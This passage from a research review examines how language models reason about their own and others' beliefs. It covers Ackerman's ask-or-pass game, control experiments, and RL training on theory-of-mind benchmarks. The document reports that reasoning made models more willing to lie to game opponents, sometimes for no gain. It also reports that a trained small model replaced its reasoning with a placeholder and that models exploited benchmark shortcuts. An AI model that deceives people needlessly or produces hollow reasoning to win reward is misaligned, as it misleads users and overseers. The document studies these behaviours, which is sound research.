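- Pass, which is free.

A correct answer earns that player's team one point, and the first team with four points wins.

In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, and B will have to say what is in the bag. The model sees this, but B doesn't. If the model passes, B will answer "apple" and the team gets nothing. If it tells B about the ball, the team gains half a point overall. Passing because the model itself knows the answer is an egocentric error.

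In another scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the model leaves while the other three stay. The model will have to say what is in the box, but somebody may have moved the apple since, and under the rules the model would not have heard about it. The correct action is to ask B, who is still in the room. GPT-5 passed when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it considered passing but asked B after noting that the others could have moved things.

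### Four skills

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people on 26 scenarios, and ran each scenario ten times per model. The main scores cover four skills, each of which requires telling two kinds of situation apart:

| Skill | When to ask or tell | When to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The model has left the room and others are still there. | The model has stayed and seen everything. |
| Teammate's knowledge | The teammate left before the contents changed. | The teammate is still in the room. |
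| True or false belief | The teammate left before the contents changed. | The teammate left, but the contents stayed the same. |
| Teammate or opponent | The model or its teammate has to answer and lacks the information. | An opponent has to answer. |

In some of the opponent scenarios, a lie also counts as correct. The two kinds of situation have equal weight, so a model that passes every time scores 50%, which is also the chance level.

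### Scores without reasoning

Ackerman reports that, without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 were at chance on every skill. Newer models reached human level at judging what others know, but none clearly beat chance on its own knowledge. The appendix has figures for seven of the more capable models:

| Model, without reasoning | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
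|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 91.7% | 56.7% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 54.0% |

These figures don't fully support the claim about older models. GPT-4o came out more than a year before GPT-5, yet it scored 90% on the teammate's knowledge, far above chance for 60 games. Claude Sonnet 4, which is slightly older than GPT-5, scored 76.7%.

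Five of the seven models scored exactly 50.0% on their own knowledge. Random guessing would rarely produce the same figure five times, so these models probably made the same choice in every game. In the printed examples of failure, the model passes, as if what it last saw must still be true.

Scores on this skill did not correlate with scores on any other skill, or with a model's general ability or release date. Ackerman notes that children also develop a similar ability late, after the age of five.

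### What changes with reasoning

With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four skills. Reasoning helped most by stopping models from telling a teammate something the teammate already knew.

Claude Opus 4.6's scores show how large this problem can be without reasoning. The tests of the teammate's knowledge and of true or false belief use the same three "tell" scenarios. Opus made only one mistake in 60 games on the first test, so it must have got nearly all of the shared games right. Its 60% on the second test therefore means it passed in only six or seven of the 30 games in which the teammate had left with a true belief. In most of the others, it presumably lost half a point by telling the teammate something the teammate already knew.

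In one such game, C puts an orange in the bag, and then B and C leave. B will have to say what is in the bag. With thinking off, Opus tells B about the orange. With thinking on, it goes back over the story, notes that B was there when C put the orange in the bag, and passes.

On ParaphrasedToMi, by contrast, reasoning made models more likely to treat informed characters as mistaken. The results may differ because the game deducts half a point for an unnecessary message, which gives the model a reason to check whether the teammate needs it.

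Reasoning also made models more likely to lie. In one scenario, opponent C knows that the bag holds an apple and will have to say so. GPT-5-chat passed when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought prompting, it worked out that C would answer correctly and told C that the bag held a brick. Reasoning models also told more lies that gained them nothing, because the opponent was already mistaken. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lie less than earlier ones, possibly because of how the companies train their character. A model that doesn't lie may therefore still understand what the opponent believes.

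### Listing what everyone knows

Ackerman ran two control experiments on the models without reasoning. The first replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, such as "B believes the bag contains an apple", while the rules and the points stayed the same. These are the average scores of the seven models:

| Skill | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% |
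| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

The models could therefore follow the rules and usually choose the right action once they had the list. Six of the seven scored 100% on their own knowledge, but DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 60.0% to 43.3%.

A hint may explain part of the gain in self-knowledge. When the model had left the room, the list stated what the container had held at that point and added, "Things can happen while you are out of the room." That sentence does more than record what the model knows, because it suggests why that knowledge might be out of date. Testing the model with a list that omits the sentence would show how much of the gain came from the hint.

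Ackerman gave the list to the seven weakest models still available, and six showed no consistent improvement. DeepSeek V3.2's score on its own knowledge fell from 30.0% to 3.3%, apparently because it mistook the list for an answer key. Choosing the right action is therefore a separate skill from knowing who knows what, and some models lack it.

### Asking instead of playing

The second control kept the stories but replaced the game action with a question that required a one-word answer. Six of the seven capable models gave usable answers. They averaged 99.7% when asked what the teammate falsely believed was in the container, and 95.0% when asked whether the teammate knew the contents for certain. They averaged 61.5% when asked whether they themselves knew the contents for certain.

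The models therefore had two different problems. They could usually say whether a teammate's belief was true or false, but often didn't use this when choosing an action, much as models in SimpleToM recognised that a shopper didn't know something but then wrongly predicted what she would do. When asked about their own knowledge, many often answered incorrectly. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 52.5% on that question.

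Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, answered the question about its own knowledge correctly 77.5% of the time but scored only 50.0% when it had to act. The seven weakest models averaged 73.8% on the same question, more than the capable models, so this skill doesn't simply improve as models get better.

### When passing is a reasonable bet

A model that passes after leaving the room isn't necessarily unaware that things may have changed. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that the apple is still in the box:

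- average gain from passing and answering "apple" = *p*
- gain from asking an honest, informed teammate = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Asking is better only if *p* is below 0.5. The rules don't specify how often objects move, so a player who expects most of them to stay put should pass. DeepSeek-R1 makes almost exactly this comparison in one of its reasoning traces. It allows for the possibility that someone moved the object, compares a guaranteed half point with a possible full point, and passes, which the game counts as an error.

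This objection weakens the evidence from the game, but it doesn't explain the answers to the direct question. "Do you know for certain?" involves no bet, and the right answer for someone who has left the room is "no", even if the apple probably hasn't moved. The people in the study also had no trouble with the task, so the intended choice seems clear enough to human players.

Another of R1's traces contains a plainer mistake. R1 quotes the rule that players outside the room don't hear about changes inside it, then reasons that the brick must still be in the basket because the story mentions no change.

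In that trace, R1 calls itself "you (A)", as the prompt does. Ackerman found that reasoning models did worse when tested on their own knowledge if they referred to themselves as "you", and better if they used "I", but very frequent use of "I" was associated with traces that repeatedly claimed to know the answer. Taking the player's point of view may help a model identify what it missed, but the evidence is only correlational. Rewriting the same scenarios in the first person would test whether the wording matters.

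Other research suggests that reasoning can make models worse at recognising what they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from and found that the reasoning models were less likely to decline questions that have no answer, even in mathematics and science. Giving the reasoning model s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy but made it decline less often when it should have. The models expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also describes models that can detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway.

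In Ackerman's game, by contrast, asking for information is one of the listed moves. A model that has learned to always reach an answer can treat "ask B" as that answer, whereas declining a question means giving none. This may be why reasoning helps in the game but hurts when a model should decline a question, though nobody has tested this directly.

### More changes of belief and more events

Ackerman also made the stories harder in two ways. Some had more changes in what the players knew, such as when someone left the room and missed a move. Others had more events that didn't affect what anyone knew about the container in question, such as moving a brick from the box to the basket and back when the question was about the bag.

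Among the models that could judge a teammate's knowledge and beliefs without reasoning, scores fell when the stories had more changes of belief but not when they had more events, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. Across all 22 models tested without reasoning, scores on the teammate's knowledge averaged 68.1% with the standard stories and 70.2% with extra events.

Ackerman compares this with human working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. A model that answers immediately has to keep track of everyone's knowledge in its internal activity. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that chat models such as Llama 3 70B do this in simple stories by linking each character to an object and its state, then looking up the right combination when they read the question. Each further change of belief plausibly makes this lookup more error-prone, but the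 two studies used different models and stories.

Reasoning models also did worse at judging others when there were more changes of belief. Unlike the other models, they were also less accurate when there were more events. A longer story gives a model that goes through all of it in writing more steps in which to make a mistake.

Their scores on their own knowledge didn't fall under either kind of load. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the models may not track their own knowledge step by step. They could succeed with a simple rule, such as "I left the room and others stayed, so I should ask", no matter how many events came before.

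### Bookkeeping or a memorised response

These results suggest that much of the benefit of reasoning comes from keeping a written record. In their reasoning traces, models typically go over the game's events and write down what each player knows before choosing an action. This record is in effect their own version of Ackerman's list, and capable models without reasoning do far better when they are given that list.

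Ackerman also considers the rival explanation that a long trace eventually produces words that trigger a memorised response. A sentence like "B believes the bag contains an apple, but it contains a ball" could prompt a model to tell B, because people in the training data usually correct each other's mistakes. The ready-made list could have the same effect, so its success doesn't rule out that explanation.

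The models are unlikely to have memorised the game itself. Ackerman searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the game. Most were rare or absent, while ordinary phrases such as "leaves the room" appeared many thousands of times. The companies' own training data could still contain similar games worded differently. Ackerman argues that the link between "I" and success also counts against mere triggering, but this is weak evidence because the pronoun could be part of the trigger.

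A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this with a different task in *Computation, Not Memory*, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and off. The model has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. It sees the state of every lock at the start. The model is later told that a lock has been switched, but not whether it is now open or closed, so it has to work this out from the history.

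With reasoning off, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning on, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier text the model could still see. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The researchers then stopped the models at 400 saved points and supplied different text before the next command. The table shows the percentage of attempts that broke the rule:

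| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of all the files and locks | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The reasoning from a different episode didn't help, so reasoning about the task isn't enough by itself to trigger the right habit. The text has to describe the actual situation.

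The accurate table helped much less than the model's own reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps only by keeping a record. These small models may resemble the weaker models in Ackerman's game, which couldn't use the list. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that models use reasoning both to update the record and to work out which action the record allows.

The researchers also swapped reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of 114 cases. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of them. When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock, the action changed in one case. The models' actions seem to depend more on the conclusion of their reasoning than on the individual entries in the record.

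This experiment involves locks instead of beliefs, so it can't show how models reason about other people. Researchers could make the same swap in Ackerman's game by giving the model reasoning from a story in which B missed the change, when B had actually seen it. If the model then told B about the ball, that would show that the written reasoning determines the action.

### Making someone believe something

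Ackerman's models could change what a player believed by telling them something. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models can do so only by controlling what people see. For example, the goal may be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

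The researchers gave 600 such tasks to six models and to people recruited online. For each task, they also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about and asked the models questions about it. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, leaving out two older models that almost never succeeded at acting:

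| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

Three of the four models were much better at answering than at acting. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and beat the human participants, although on tasks with only true beliefs it scored 87.5% and people scored 89.4%. Its results also varied more between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. The comparison with people isn't exact, because they used a click-and-drag display and the models used text commands.

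Slater and colleagues let the models use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens at each step but did not run them with reasoning off, so the study doesn't show how much reasoning contributed. GPT-5's lead could come from better reasoning, more training in carrying out tasks, or both.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also compared acting with answering, in a simulated home where agents have private information and can send only a few messages. It kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information. On the hard tasks, o3 succeeded in 5.0% of runs but correctly answered 52.5% of questions about what other agents knew. No model completed any hard task in all three of its runs. A common mistake was to withhold information that a partner needed, the same error as passing when B has missed a change.

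Scores on the hard tasks were low partly because the program that wrote the tasks worked mostly from examples that recent models had failed. On the standard tasks, the gap was sometimes reversed, with Gemini-Pro succeeding in 39.2% of runs but answering only 27.5% of the questions correctly. A model can apparently coordinate well without being able to report accurately what its partners know. Juneja and colleagues didn't switch reasoning off either.

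### Finding oneself in a grid

Another 2025 study, *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, tested a more basic kind of self-knowledge. The model has to reach a goal in a grid without knowing at first which figure it controls. People first find out which figure is theirs and then head for the goal. An earlier experiment, *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), found that 124 players of simple video games were nearly optimal at this, while well-known game-playing algorithms were far from it.

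GPT-4o was also close to optimal at finding its figure. The reasoning model o4-mini could not do this, but o3 could. The researchers attribute o3's success to more advanced training, such as learning to backtrack. The result alone doesn't establish this, because o3 is also more capable in general. But the comparison does show that a chat model can have an ability that a newer reasoning model lacks. Running o3 and o4-mini at several effort levels would help show whether o4-mini fails because it reasons too much or because it is a weaker model.

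## Training models to reason about other minds

Reasoning models learn to reason mostly on mathematics, code and logic, so their mixed results on questions about other people's beliefs have two possible explanations. Reasoning may do little to improve perspective taking, or the habits that models learn on mathematics may not carry over to it. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by training a model to reason about beliefs directly, using R1's training method with questions from theory-of-mind benchmarks instead of mathematics problems.

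### High scores with almost no reasoning

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions. Most came from the program that writes HiToM's stories, and none of those went beyond third order. The rest came from ExploreToM, a benchmark whose stories a search program designs to be hard for language models. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model to reproduce the correct answers, with no reasoning at all. These are the scores on 600 new fourth-order questions:

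| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the smallest model scored far higher than GPT-4o (46.2%), but it had stopped reasoning. In one example, its entire trace is "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt, followed by the right answer. The 1.5B model's responses to HiToM questions became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The training rewarded only the layout and the final answer, so a small model earned no extra reward for writing steps that didn't help it answer correctly.

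The 7B models kept writing full traces, and these had real content. When Lu and colleagues gave the long-context model's traces to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. It still reached 77.3% after they removed the concluding sentence, which often contained the answer. Yet fine-tuning on answers brought the same 7B model to within a point of reinforcement learning, so the reasoning hardly improved its accuracy. (Fine-tuning did ruin the models' mathematics, which reinforcement learning left almost unchanged.)

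Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on these benchmarks without explicit, human-like reasoning about minds. After training on 3,200 examples, a model with half a billion parameters seems more likely to have found a pattern in how the program generates its stories than to be tracking beliefs internally without writing out its reasoning.

### Finding the shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such patterns in eight benchmarks:

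1. A language model reads a sample of questions with their answers and proposes simple rules that might produce the answers.
2. The researchers turn each rule into a short program.
3. They run the program on other questions from the same benchmark. A rule counts as a shortcut if it beats guessing, or always choosing the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points.

The audit also measured whether superficial features, such as an option's length, predict the correct option. Four benchmarks failed the audit: HiToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi, the older collection that ParaphrasedToMi is based on.

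One rule answered 95% of HiToM questions correctly, and 99% of those at third and fourth order. It gives the object's location at the time the outermost character in the question left. The rule can't be quite right as worded, because it gives the wrong answer to "Where does Lily think Sophia thinks the pepper is?" in the pepper story. The correct answer there is the pepper's location when the first of the two named characters left. Neither rule requires tracking nested beliefs.

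Many ExploreToM questions ask about a room when the story mentions only one. An example in Lu and colleagues' paper asks which room Abigail thinks Kayla will search for a backpack, but the whole story takes place in one tent. Naming the only room is possible for 58% of the benchmark and is correct in 98% of those cases. In FANToM's two-option factual questions, if one option states that the text "does not provide" the information, the other is always correct.

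The case against ToMi is weaker. The two rules that Zhong and colleagues describe apply to questions about where an object really is or where it was at the beginning. Answering those questions with the last or first container is just reading the story, and it doesn't help with questions about beliefs.

Shortcuts do more damage in training than in testing. After training on ExploreToM, a 7B model scored 94% to 96% on that benchmark whichever training method the researchers used, but its HiToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%. An AI judge rated the logical consistency of the model's reasoning at 1.0 out of 10, down from 4.5 before training.

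*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) reports similar problems. A 7B model trained on HiToM's first three orders scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which were not in its training data. A model that worked through the beliefs one by one should find the first-order questions easiest. Sarangi and Salam trained seven models on different combinations of HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, then tested them on another benchmark, OpenToM. The models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model reached 59.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. They conclude that the trained models had learned statistical patterns in the training data instead of a general ability. The later audit supports this, since all three training sets failed it.

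### Training with and without thinking

For their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues used the four benchmarks that passed. OpenToM has stories about moved objects, with questions about beliefs and attitudes, and ToMATO has the conversations described earlier. The other two, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, combine text with video. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways: fine-tuning on the correct answers, reinforcement learning in which the model answered immediately, and reinforcement learning in which it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

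| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without thinking | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 89.1% | 90.0% |

Reinforcement learning with thinking and reinforcement learning without it start from the same model and reward the same correct answers, so the difference in their results is good evidence that reasoning itself helps. The version without thinking did no better than fine-tuning, which also suggests that thinking matters more than the training method. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning would test this, but Zhong and colleagues left it out because good examples are expensive to collect.

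More than half of the 10-point gap on OpenToM comes from one type of question, which asks how a character feels about another character's action. For example, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but someone moves them away. Reinforcement learning without thinking left the model at 36% on these questions, the same as before training, while reinforcement learning with thinking raised it to 76%. On the other six types, the model averaged 85.8% without thinking and 91.3% with it.

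The thinking model's advantage over the fine-tuned model comes largely from more complex questions. Both scored 95.0% on OpenToM's first-order questions, but on second-order questions the thinking model scored 87.7%, compared with 77.3% for the fine-tuned model. The thinking model also did better on the video benchmarks, by 9.0 points on MMToM and 5.9 on MuMA-ToM.

On ExploreToM, the order was reversed, with the thinking model last by less than two points. Zhong and colleagues argue that this explains why Lu and colleagues saw no benefit from reasoning, since extended thinking doesn't help when a simple rule produces the answer.

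### How far the training carries over

Reasoning learned on simpler questions helped with harder ones. After training on only first-order OpenToM questions, the thinking model answered 74.3% of second-order ones correctly. The fine-tuned model reached 65.3% and the untrained one 45.7%. On ToMATO, the thinking model led the fine-tuned one by 3 points.

Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-5 change a few words in each story so that the right answer changed too, for instance from "like" to "dislike". A model that relies on the wrong clues tends to repeat its old answer.

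| Training | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, changed | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 83.1% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

These averages also yield a minimum for how often a model that got the original right also got the changed version right:

minimum share = (original accuracy + changed accuracy − 1) ÷ original accuracy

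On OpenToM, this share is 79% for the thinking model and 59% for the fine-tuned one. The true shares are higher if a model failed both versions of some stories.

Results were weakest on datasets the models weren't trained on. After training on OpenToM, the thinking model improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, while the fine-tuned model dropped to 56.8%. The thinking model's gain was about an eighth of the gain from training on ToMATO itself, which raised the score to 90.0%. The thinking model also gained 9 points on ExploreToM, but that benchmark's shortcuts make the result hard to interpret. None of these tests included the model trained by reinforcement learning without thinking, so they don't show whether thinking caused the better transfer.

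### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach the right answer by picking a plausible option and then inventing a justification. To discourage this, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, reward three qualities of the reasoning in addition to the layout and final answer:

- **Order.** GPT-4o judges whether the model notices the social cues, interprets them and works out people's goals before it chooses a response.
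- **Content.** A separate model scores whether each stage fits the story. It learned from about 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning, and agreed with human experts on 87.5% of a sample of 200 pairs.
- **Length.** The model loses reward for repeating itself and for traces that are too short or too long.

The parts combine roughly as follows:

total reward = layout × (answer + order + content) × length

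The three terms in brackets are also weighted, and the weights for order and content increase during training. The length factor multiplies everything else, so even a correct answer receives little reward if its trace is too long. About half the reward remains at the upper limit of 2,500 (presumably tokens), and only 12% at 2,600.

The training questions come from ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 that experts wrote with deliberate traps, such as changes that a character doesn't see. People scored 89% on it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 700 of the questions and kept 100 for testing. These are some of the results for the 8B model, which reasons before answering in every column:

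| Benchmark | Before training | Answer and layout rewards only | All rewards | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench-Hard, test questions | 39.8% | 50.4% | 62.8% | 44.8% |
| SimpleToM | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% | 76.4% |
| HiToM | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% | 70.3% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 58.8% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 74.5% |

Training on 700 questions brought a small model close to o3. Rewarding correct answers accounted for about four fifths of the 8B model's average gain but only about half of the 4B model's, so the 4B model benefited more from guidance on how to reason.

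One ToMBench question illustrates the kind of error the content reward is meant to prevent. A robot that lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human starts to spin, and the model must decide what the robot is imitating. The 8B model trained with all the rewards ruled out planets and dancers because the robot couldn't know about them. The version trained only on answers leaned towards the dancer, which the story's description suggests.

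The jump on SimpleToM is harder to interpret, because that benchmark has no informed characters. Many of the training questions involve changes that a character doesn't see, and a model that had only learned from them to assume that characters are unaware would also do well. A reminder of the character's mental state had a similar effect without any training, raising o3 from 76.4% to 96.7% and GPT-5 from 73.6% to 99.2%. So reasoning models, like the chat models Gu and colleagues tested, can use what a character knows once the prompt states it.

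Removing the length reward made the 8B model's traces about 250% longer and lowered its HiToM score from 70.8% to 62.7%. The 4B model's score fell by less than 2 points. Overlong reasoning may therefore hurt performance on nested beliefs, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

Wu and colleagues also state that their 4B model beats Llama 3.1 70B on every benchmark, but their table shows it losing on TactfulToM, which is about white lies. When Llama reasons step by step, it outscores the 4B model on five of the eight benchmarks.

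### Taking the perspective first

Developers can also guide a model's reasoning without training it. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits each question into two prompts. In the paper's example, a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk, and a man replaces the milk with oat milk while she isn't looking. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and a customer receives the drink. The question is what kind of latte the woman believes the customer got.

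1. The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events the woman knows about. The model lists the whole milk, the cinnamon and the serving of the drink.
2. The second prompt contains only this list and the question. The model answers "whole milk with cinnamon".

With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the mention of oat milk stays in the prompt and often ends up in the answer. The two-step method removes it before the model answers, so the model can hardly make an egocentric error if it got the first step right. Wilf and colleagues found that putting both steps in one prompt worked much less well for GPT-3.5. A reasoning trace has the same limitation, because the full story is still in the model's context even if the model lists what the woman knows.

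These are the chat models' scores on ToMi's false-belief questions:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.3% | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 40.0% |

On false-belief questions, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of three of the four models, while the two-step prompt raised three of the four above their direct-answer scores. But if these questions made up 400 of the 1,000 in the test, as the published decimals suggest, GPT-4's accuracy on the rest fell from about 94% with direct answers to 88% with the two-step prompt.

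The method also depends on how well the model can filter the story. When Zhong and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, the OpenToM score rose only from 46.4% to 49.7%, compared with 89.1% after training with thinking.

A single filter isn't enough for nested beliefs. If we assume that the man in the latte story saw the whole milk and knows that the woman missed the swap, there are four possible questions with four different answers:

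| Question | Relevant events | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the customer get? | whole milk, swap, cinnamon | oat milk with cinnamon |
| What does the woman think? | whole milk, cinnamon | whole milk with cinnamon |
| What does the man think? | whole milk, swap | plain oat milk |
| What does the man think the woman thinks? | whole milk | plain whole milk |

To answer the last question, the model has to start from the man's version of the story and remove what the woman missed. Removing what she missed from the original story would leave in the cinnamon, which the man doesn't know about.

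RecToM, the method of Lei and colleagues described earlier, constructs the views in this order. The model first converts each event into facts that become true or stop being true, and a program keeps a running list of them. The method then builds the man's view from the facts he could observe. Where he could observe nothing, it carries forward his last belief, updated with anything he was told.

Lei and colleagues tested both methods on newer models that can reason before answering. These are the scores on FANToM's belief questions:

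| Model | Chain of thought | Two-step prompt | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.0% | 85.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.5% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 68.8% | 75.3% | 86.1% |

On HiToM, the two-step prompt raised GPT-5.4 from 77.8% to 89.8% and Gemma 4 from 76.0% to 83.8%, but made almost no difference to the other two models, which already scored above 90%. So taking the perspective first still helps some models that can reason, though less than it helped GPT-4 on ToMi.

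The two-step prompt can also make a model too quick to assume that a character is unaware of something. On BigToM stories in which the character's belief is true, the prompt lowered Gemma 4's accuracy from 88.0% to 78.5%, while RecToM raised it to 98.5%. RecToM's results seem to depend a good deal on the list of facts. When Lei and colleagues removed the list but kept the filtering, HiToM scores fell by 4 to 11 points.

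RecToM's remaining errors often concern what someone could perceive. In one story, Leonardo explicitly doesn't notice a branch falling from a tree, but the model recorded that he saw it. In FANToM, models sometimes treated a person who heard only the end of a conversation as knowing all of it. A careful procedure can't correct such mistakes because every later step builds on them.

### Representing which way someone faces

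For pictures, a model may need a better representation of the scene before reasoning can help. Leonard and Scott Murray worked with LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open vision model that does well when a person in the picture shares the camera's view and usually fails when the person faces the camera. They added new tokens to its vocabulary, in two versions:

- Embodiment tokens give the positions of a person's shoulders and hips and the direction of the torso, in eight steps.
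- Rotation tokens give the position of each relevant object and the direction it faces, in ten steps.

The model first learned to produce these tokens from photographs, then to use them to answer questions about left and right. The table shows accuracy when the person's view was opposed to the camera's, averaged over direct and step-by-step answers:

| Test | Original model | Embodiment tokens | Rotation tokens |
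|---|---|---|---|
| Figure beside a cube | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| Toy figures | 27% | 78% | 87% |
| Photographs of people | 14% | 86% | 91% |

The models did about as well when they answered directly as when they reasoned first, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains. With embodiment tokens, the model got 100% of the opposed figure-and-cube pictures right when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned first.

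The new vocabulary may not be essential either. Leonard and Murray trained control models on the same information in ordinary words, and these were nearly as good overall. They did worse than the models trained with tokens on the figure-and-cube pictures, but as well or better on a test of everyday photographs that included animals and chairs. On the photographs, the original model scored 40%, the model with embodiment tokens 54%, the one with rotation tokens 62%, and the two text versions 62% and 63%. Embodiment tokens carried over less well, probably because objects such as chairs lack body parts like shoulders. Each test except the figure-and-cube one had only about 40 to 45 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

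But both kinds of token lowered accuracy on photographs in which the person shared the camera's view, from 83% to 58% with embodiment tokens and from 80% to 65% with rotation tokens. The models had apparently learned to swap left and right too often. Learning when to swap is enough to answer many of these questions, as it was for the reasoning models that used the mirroring shortcut. Questions about how a 6 or a 9 looks to someone standing sideways would test whether the tokens help with more than swapping.
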